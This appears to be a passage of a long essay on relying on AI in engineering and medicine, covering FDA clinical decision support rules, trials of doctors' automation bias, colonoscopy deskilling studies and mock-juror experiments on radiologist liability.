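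AI could make such shared errors more common. Say that a designer lets a serious mistake through in 1% of designs, and that an independent checker misses one in twenty of those. The mistake then survives in 0.05% of designs, or one in 2,000. Now suppose that both firms use the same AI model and that 40% of the serious mistakes come from a flaw in it, which the checker's copy also has. The checker misses all of those and one in twenty of the rest:

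(1% × 0.4) + (1% × 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.43%

That is about one design in 230, nearly nine times as many, even though two firms still signed. A different AI model would help only to the extent that its developer had not trained it on the same examples and mistakes.

A further problem arises when an AI system searches for the cheapest design that a structural program will accept. If the program underestimates the force in some kind of corner, as Sleipner's did, designs with thin corners will pass and cost less, so the search will tend to pick them. Running the chosen design through the same program again won't reveal the error. The checker needs a different method, such as a finer model, an unrelated program or a hand calculation of the total load. A client could require the two firms to tell each other which AI tools they use, so that they can avoid using the same one.

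### Discipline so far

No engineering board appears to have published a decision disciplining an engineer for relying on AI, but boards do discipline engineers for conduct that careless use of AI would produce. In August 2025, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE) penalized an engineer for sealing materially deficient structural plans for a duplex in Jacksonville, a violation that does not depend on what software he used. FBPE's *Final Order* (2025) required him to pay a $1,000 fine and $2,557.95 in costs, and barred him from practising structural engineering until he had passed a 16-hour examination.

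Boards also punish engineers who lend out their seals. In the US Virgin Islands, an engineer let another man put his seal on surveys, although the engineer was not a licensed surveyor, had done no surveying work and had not visited the properties. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* reports that a student had made the computer-generated seal, which misspelled the engineer's name, and that the man who used it told the board "everyone does it". An engineer who seals an AI system's drawings without reading them does much the same as the engineer who lent his seal.

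A low number of AI cases is weak evidence that engineers are using AI well. North Carolina's board had 164 cases of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year. According to Evans's figures, 47% of its engineering cases came from the public and 21% from other engineers. These people can see a cracked wall or a bad drawing, but they usually can't see how the engineer produced the design. NSPE's ethics board recommended that engineers consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role, but found no general duty to do so.

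In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes that complaint investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under appropriate oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the result. She expects inconsistent guidance until the states' rules settle. Boards could also act before anyone complains, by picking sealed projects at random and asking the engineers the kind of questions that California's rule describes.

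## The US rule for medical software whose reasoning a doctor can review

Engineering boards expect engineers to review what their software produces. In 2016 the US Congress gave doctors' reviews a larger role by making them part of the test for whether the government regulates medical software. If a doctor can review the basis of a program's recommendations, and the developer does not intend the doctor to rely primarily on them, the developer may not have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the program works. The doctor's review then replaces the regulator's, which is reasonable only if doctors usually notice bad advice when they review it. Researchers have run several experiments to test whether they do.

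### Four conditions for escaping regulation

The FDA regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device covers much medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act narrowed the definition in December 2016 by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the FDA's guidance on how it interprets these criteria.

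Software fails the first criterion if it analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements. A stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, but a single blood glucose result is not. The tool that reads brain scans would fail this criterion and so count as a device, however well it explained its answers. The second criterion requires the software to work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.

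The third criterion requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional, so a program that advises patients directly is a device. The fourth makes the exemption depend on whether the developer intends the software to let the doctor "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not "rely primarily" on any of them when she diagnoses or treats a particular patient.

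The statute requires only that a doctor be able to "independently" review the basis of the advice, not that the doctor be able to independently verify the advice. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A doctor can review the basis of that advice by confirming those facts and reading the guideline the program applied.

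The fourth criterion also depends on what the developer intends. A developer can meet it without proving that doctors review the advice or catch errors in it. The guidance says only that some developers may need to do usability testing.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA published its first final guidance on the criteria in September 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the changes incremental. The guidance is not legally binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency intends to pursue.

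The biggest change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. Under the guidance, such software still fails the third criterion, because a specific answer directs the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as more explicitly permitting single recommendations. The software is still legally a device, though, and the FDA could change its policy.

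Small differences in what a program does can determine whether it benefits from the new policy, as the agency's March presentation to developers shows (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)). A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with one diagnosis benefits, but a program that also reads the image does not. A program that works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the program itself estimates how probable they are. If it wrongly rules out the correct diagnosis, the doctor will see a single diagnosis and no list of alternatives to remind her of the correct one.

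The FDA used to treat urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. It now considers urgency under the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours cannot. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device. The FDA thinks urgency worsens automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no warning appeared, as could happen to the doctor with the clean brain scan.

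The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used to develop it and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. The FDA also asks developers to put the most important information first so that doctors are not overwhelmed by detail.

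Most of this describes the software in general, so it helps a doctor judge the program overall but not check its advice about a particular patient. To check that advice, she needs the facts about the patient and an account of how the program applied its rules to them. A program that matches a kidney patient's results to a published guideline can provide that account. A large language model seems less able to, because the explanation it writes may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

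### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also relies on people to catch errors, but human oversight does not exempt a system from regulation. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Developers also have other duties, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping and accuracy, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* by the law firm Kennedys.

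Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that the amending law was in force. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they will apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, written before the amendment became law, puts medical devices in the later group.

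If doctors are poor at catching errors, the other duties would still protect patients in Europe. American patients whose doctors use exempt software have no regulator protecting them, so the American rule depends much more on how well doctors review the software's advice.

### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

The most direct test is to give doctors advice that the researchers know to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. The researchers randomly chose half the doctors to receive the recommendations unaltered.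 For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Reviewers scored each doctor's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors who received the planted errors also put the right diagnosis first less often, by about 18 percentage points.

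Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The drop was presumably larger among doctors who read the bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician. These doctors had time, training and other sources, which are roughly the conditions the fourth criterion assumes.

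The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice and cannot show that doctors would have done better alone. Half the advice given to the second group was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but doctors might be less likely to notice them because they would have little reason to doubt a system that is nearly always right.

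A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make doctors more suspicious of AI advice when suspicion was warranted. 72 doctors with AI training considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of them. One group saw only the advice. The other group first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, then saw a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher than the first, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

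The researchers had planted these errors, however, so there was no particular reason for the three models behind the traffic light to make them too. When ChatGPT makes a mistake unprompted, the cause may be a gap in the medical literature or a misleading detail in the case that leads all four models to the same mistake, and the light would then be green. To find out how much the method helps in practice, researchers would need to repeat the trial with ChatGPT's own mistakes.

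### Whether explanations and citations help

The FDA assumes in its guidance that doctors can judge advice better if they know the reasons for it, but the experiments suggest that reasons often make advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) studied 46 doctors who answered questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64% of the time. When the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time.

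Citations changed both figures. Doctors adopted correct advice 34% of the time when it came without a supporting citation and 77% of the time when it came with one. But doctors who had the right answer resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one. The questions on which the model offered citations may have differed from the others, so the citations might not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result is awkward for a rule that expects developers to show their sources.

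A citation proves little until somebody reads the source. Steven Howe's brief, for example, cited real cases for claims they did not support. A doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to read a clinical trial before prescribing an antibiotic, and she may take the citation as evidence that someone else has already checked the source.

Explanations had a milder effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations therefore improved overall performance, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

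Earlier studies of other kinds of AI had similar results. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that advice from a deliberately biased AI system reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations. The explanations were pictures, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they did not eliminate the harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews such studies and finds that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. It also describes an experiment on skin diseases in which explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

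The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One randomly chosen group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the other two formats, 5.0 and 2.5 points, were not statistically significant.

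Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its answers, so the groups received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That extra correct answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between those two groups of radiologists. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same diagnoses and vary only the explanation.

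The FDA's third criterion favours lists over single answers, but in this experiment the ranked list was the least useful format. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that it also created a higher risk of following incorrect advice, even though a list seems safer because it invites the doctor to choose. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4's first choice was right in only 13 of the 20 cases, although the list included the correct diagnosis in 16. A radiologist who always accepted the first choice would have missed three diagnoses that were on the list.

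### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes an early trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues. Doctors who could use the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. If doctors had kept the model's right answers and corrected its wrong ones, they would have scored higher than the model alone. Many of them must have seen good advice and not used it, which is the opposite of automation bias but equally damaging to the case for human review.

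Later trials found better results for doctors working with AI. *AI Consilium* describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on treatment and other patient care decisions, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. They did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors saw the AI's opinion first and others formed their own before seeing it. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

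So either doctors have learned to use AI better or the software has become easier to use well, but on these tests the doctors' review added little or nothing to the AI's accuracy. Like the emergency study, though, these tests used written cases, in which somebody had already decided which facts to collect.

Doctors also find AI advice hardest to review in complex cases, where review is most needed. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), researchers used an AI model that gave good advice overall but did worse in complex cases. They withheld its advice from each of 228 doctors for one case, and the doctors chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of those cases. Doctors who miss the best treatment more than half the time on their own are poorly placed to correct the model when its advice is also worse.

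### Screening programmes where the combination worked

Doctors and AI have done much better together at finding cancers and growths that may become cancerous. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk. High-risk mammograms usually went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

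Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear, so the extra detection did not come from raising more false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, as missed cancers usually do, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the AI group did at least about as well.

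Software has produced similar results in colonoscopy. As the doctor moves a camera through the bowel, the software highlights possible polyps, and she removes any that could turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, also described by Sánchez, the software raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40.4% to 54.8%. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose among US Veterans Health Administration doctors at every skill level.

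With these programmes, the doctor has to check something much simpler than a diagnosis. The software marks a spot, and she can look at it. If she is still unsure, she can remove the polyp or order a biopsy, and a laboratory will tell her whether the suspicion was right. Most false alarms take up only a few seconds of her time. When a language model proposes a rare disease from a page of symptoms, there is often no spot to look at, and any test that could confirm or rule out the disease may be slow or risky.

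Neither MASAI nor the colonoscopy trial had a group in which the software worked alone, so they are better evidence that AI helps doctors than that doctors correct AI. The main weakness is still that doctors may overlook a growth the software does not mark. Sánchez cites smaller experiments in which doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. MASAI could detect such misses only by following the women for long enough.

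Congress did not have this evidence in 2016, and its rule fits the evidence badly. Software that analyses images is always a device under the first criterion, although the best evidence that doctors and AI work well together comes from images. The exemption is for software that gives advice based on written information, where doctors have been worse at telling good recommendations from bad. The first criterion is still defensible, because doctors cannot review how software reads an image. But the fourth criterion relies too heavily on doctors' ability to follow the reasoning behind written advice as a safeguard.

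The FDA could strengthen that safeguard without a new statute by recommending a different kind of usability test. A developer could plant errors in some of its product's recommendations, as Qazi and colleagues did, and measure how many a few dozen doctors catch with and without the explanations. If the doctors caught no more errors with the explanations, the developer could hardly say that the explanations let them review the advice.

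### Whether doctors lose the ability to check

A doctor who reviews AI output every day may also become worse at the work she is supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, colonoscopies were randomly assigned, by appointment date, to be done with or without the software. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

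The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the software became less motivated and less focused without it.

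The study chose at random which days used AI, but not which patients came before the change and which came after. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. A bigger concern is that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 1,382 colonoscopies from after the change, 74% more than from before it. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

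The results with the software on add to that doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, more than on days without AI but less than the 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could equally have lowered detection both with and without AI.

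Two other studies found no loss of skill. A Japanese team led by Okumura followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The team included developers of the software, so the findings call for some caution.

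Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. After they stopped, they did no better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

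The Norwegian study was small, but its result is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. After experienced Norwegian doctors gave up AI, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original level, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The studies counted different things, and a smaller loss remains possible. Mori, who worked on both studies, had earlier told critics, together with Budzyń and Romańczyk, that the Polish study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

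Three months also seems a short time for a doctor to forget what she has practised for decades. If the Polish effect was real, a lapse in attention is more likely than a loss of knowledge, and attention should be easier to restore. The danger may be greater for doctors who train with AI from the start and never learn to work without it. The less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so their results are weak evidence about beginners.

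In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who hand part of a task to reliable software may be putting their attention to better use. They think this becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. They propose that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Patients examined during that practice might lose the benefit of the software, so hospitals would do better to use simulated cases where they can.

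## Radiologists who overrule an AI: how jurors and courts judge them

A radiologist who keeps her skills still has to decide when to trust them over the software. If she overrules an AI system and is wrong, the hospital's files may contain strong evidence against her. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images. Her patient's lawyer can then tell the jury, for example, that the AI found a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it.

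No court appears to have published a ruling on whether a doctor was negligent for overruling a diagnostic AI system. But researchers have asked members of the public to decide invented cases as jurors would.

### Missed bleeds and missed cancers

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published one such experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. Of the 1,334 participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed a cancer in the chest. In both stories the patient or the family sued. Everyone answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

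Each participant read one of five versions of the story, chosen at random. The first did not mention AI. In two versions an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it had found it. Some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the results in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

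| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, the share of people siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 for the cancer than in the version without AI. When the AI missed the abnormality too, it did not clearly help her, since those differences could be due to chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein calls the increase in support for the patient an "AI penalty". He suspects that people assume AI "is magic and gets everything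 perfect".

Jurors had some reason to hold the alert against her, because it showed that the bleed was detectable and was a warning sign much like the ones Judge Cote expected WorldCom's underwriters to follow up. But the standard of care depends on what a competent radiologist would have seen, and software may detect patterns that no radiologist would notice. A juror who reasons that she should have seen the bleed because the machine did is holding her to the machine's standard. Another juror might accept that the bleed was hard to see and still blame her for not asking a colleague to look. Jurors answered only one question, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these two reasons for blaming her.

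Hindsight was a problem for radiologists in court long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once somebody points out an abnormality, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI alert probably makes this worse, because the radiologist can no longer say that the abnormality became obvious only afterwards.

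Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in the bleed case. Those who knew that half the alerts were false judged her no more harshly than participants who had read nothing about AI. In the cancer case, the error rates moved opinion by only 6 or 7 points, which could easily be chance in groups of about 136 people.

It is less clear that the error rates helped anyone judge better. Suppose half of the alerts are false, and the radiologist spots nine out of ten bleeds and never sees one that isn't there. Out of 100 scans with alerts, 50 have bleeds. She misses five of those and correctly dismisses the alerts on the other 50 scans. So when she sees nothing on a scan with an alert, the chance of a bleed is still 5 in 55, or about 9%. The patient's lawyer could argue that this was far too high for her not to investigate further.

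The 1% figure can mislead too. If only one scan in 100 showed a bleed, a program that cleared every scan would be wrong about 1% of them, but it would miss every bleed. Jurors would learn more from the share of bleeds that the program misses.

These results are mildly reassuring for the doctor whose tool found nothing on her patient's brain scan. Participants were no harsher on a radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake, and in the bleed case they were more lenient when told that the AI was rarely wrong about the scans it cleared.

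### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 Bernstein's team published a second experiment, with 282 participants, in *Nature Health*. In the case it used, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, so they first need a scan to rule out a bleed. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

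In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when she read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) when she read it twice. The lower figure is close to what the team had found when no AI was involved, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

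The second reading didn't help this patient, because the radiologist made the same mistake twice. Participants may have given her credit for looking again, or for forming her own opinion before the software could influence it. To find out which, the researchers would need to test a version where she reads the scan twice after seeing the alert. They also tested only a case where the AI was right.

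A hospital might adopt double reading just to protect its radiologists from lawsuits. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and his colleagues expect it to make diagnosis more accurate too, by reducing automation bias, but their experiment measured jurors' opinions, not radiologists' accuracy. They also accept that double reading may take longer. If a second look took one minute, a radiologist with 60 scans a day would lose an hour.

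A radiologist could also avoid the penalty by never disagreeing with an alert. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that doctors already have an incentive to do this, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. Radiologists seem to be resisting so far. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* found that, of 65 surveyed radiologists who used an AI tool for brain bleeds, only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. If these radiologists act on their opinions, they must overrule the tool often, and one of them will eventually be wrong.

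### How well mock jurors predict verdicts

The participants read a short description online and answered alone, whereas real jurors see the scan, hear from the radiologist and expert witnesses, and argue with each other. The lack of expert witnesses probably matters most, because they tell a jury what a competent radiologist would have done. The differences between versions are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. An alert may well hurt the radiologist's defence in a real courtroom too, but the results don't establish that patients would win 73% of such trials.

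Both experiments also involve patients harmed by a missed diagnosis, not patients who had an unnecessary operation because a radiologist accepted an AI's false alarm. Jurors might judge that radiologist just as harshly, in which case always agreeing with the AI would not be safe either.

Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The experiments are still somewhat relevant to those claims, because lawyers decide what to offer by guessing what a jury would do. The experiments are much less relevant to England, where judges decide medical negligence claims without a jury.

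### Blame for following and for overruling

In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil of the University of Texas at Austin and Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers of Johns Hopkins argue that AI leaves doctors exposed whatever they do. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they cite research in which people consistently held doctors more liable for harm involving AI than they held hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. They call expecting a doctor to know when to trust the software "an immense, almost superhuman, burden".

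In Texas McCombs' *Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI*, Patil says that a doctor who ignores the AI and makes a mistake has to explain why she ignored it. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, people blame her because they can't blame a machine. She also doesn't choose which system her hospital buys. Patil and two coauthors want hospitals to give doctors checklists for judging AI advice, practice on simulated patients, and data on where each tool has done well or badly.

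The article is an opinion piece with no new data. Its claim that this pressure will cause burnout and more mistakes rests on research about anxious decision-makers in general, and Patil says that applying it to doctors is an extrapolation. The Bernstein results also suggest that the two kinds of blame are unequal, since participants were harsher on a radiologist who overruled a correct AI than on one whose AI had made the same mistake. But the proposal about data would help with either kind. If a radiologist knows that her hospital's tool gives false alarms on scans with a particular artefact, she can later explain to a jury why she overruled it.

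### Why there are so few rulings

Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) called the case law "sparse", and it has not grown much since. Mello and Guha note in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) that some lawyers nevertheless give hospitals dire warnings about liability. When Berz analysed the English law in 2026, the available precedents concerned matters such as an employer's failure to measure noise.

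Settlements keep many disputes out of the public record, and a claim that goes to trial can take years. Lawsuits over earlier kinds of imaging were also slow to arrive. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, compared with eight years for CT scans and four for MRI. If AI follows that pattern, a shortage of rulings in 2026 is weak evidence about whether doctors are using it carefully.

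Without rulings, legal scholars have to work from general principles, and they disagree about what a doctor should do when an AI system gives her advice.

### Price's grid

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out eight scenarios, which differ in whether an AI system recommends the standard treatment or an unusual one, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. In four of them the patient gets the right treatment, so nobody has a claim.

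In the other four, the patient is worse off because the doctor followed bad advice or rejected good advice. Price and colleagues predict that her liability will usually depend on whether she gave the standard treatment. If she did, she is probably not liable, even if the AI had correctly told her to do something else. If she gave an unusual treatment, she probably is, even if the AI had recommended it. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore use AI only to confirm what she was going to do anyway. That would waste much of its value, because the patients it could help most are those for whom the standard treatment is wrong.

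They expected this to change in stages. HealthExec quotes them as saying that reliance on AI "will likely be a defense to liability well before" doctors are liable for rejecting it. In October 2025, Gerke was still warning that unclear liability could slow the safe adoption of AI, according to Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025).

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the grid on a representative sample of American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received AI advice on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual one was 4,500 mg. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same choice, with higher scores meaning less blame.

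| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Prediction from the grid | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose (wrong) | Followed it | Not liable | 5.77 |
| Standard dose (right) | Rejected it | Liable | 3.87 |
| Unusual dose (wrong) | Followed it | Liable | 5.09 |
| Unusual dose (right) | Rejected it | Not liable | 4.55 |

The first two rows fit the grid, but the last two contradict it. When the AI recommended five times the usual dose, participants thought it somewhat more reasonable to give that dose than to stay with the standard one. They seem to have cared about both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI. As in Bernstein's experiments, doctors who rejected correct advice were judged most harshly.

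The researchers excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished the survey because they failed comprehension questions about the story. The exclusions were uneven, leaving 401 people in the first row and 284 in the last, which could have distorted the comparison, but the results held when the researchers included everyone. A bigger limitation is that they collected the answers in March 2020, before most people had used a chatbot.

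Tobia and colleagues do not show that the grid gets the law wrong, because a judge can throw out a weak claim before a jury hears it, and experts would have told a real jury what other oncologists do. But in American courts that use the "reasonable physician" standard, ordinary people's ideas of what is reasonable can influence the verdict more.

The grid also fits drug doses much better than scans. An oncologist can look up the standard dose before she decides. A radiologist's job is to report what is on the scan, so she does not choose between a standard reading and an unusual one. If she misses a bleed, the dispute is about whether a competent radiologist would have seen it and whether the AI's alert should have made her look harder, and the grid doesn't cover either issue.

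### Froomkin's prediction

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau expected the law to push doctors the other way. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a law review article also published in 2019, they argue that once a machine is demonstrably better at some kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use it. A hospital that kept using human diagnosticians would be negligent if a patient came to harm, much as the tug owners were for having no working radios. A doctor who had the machine and overruled it would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk".

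Such a rule would help patients at first, but Froomkin and colleagues fear that hospitals would then need and train fewer diagnosticians, leaving fewer people able to notice when the machine was wrong. The machine's diagnoses would also fill the databases used to train its successors. Suppose an AI system mistakes a rare kind of stroke for migraine. Doctors treat the patients for migraine and record that diagnosis, the next version learns the same mistake, and there may be no data to suggest a different diagnosis.

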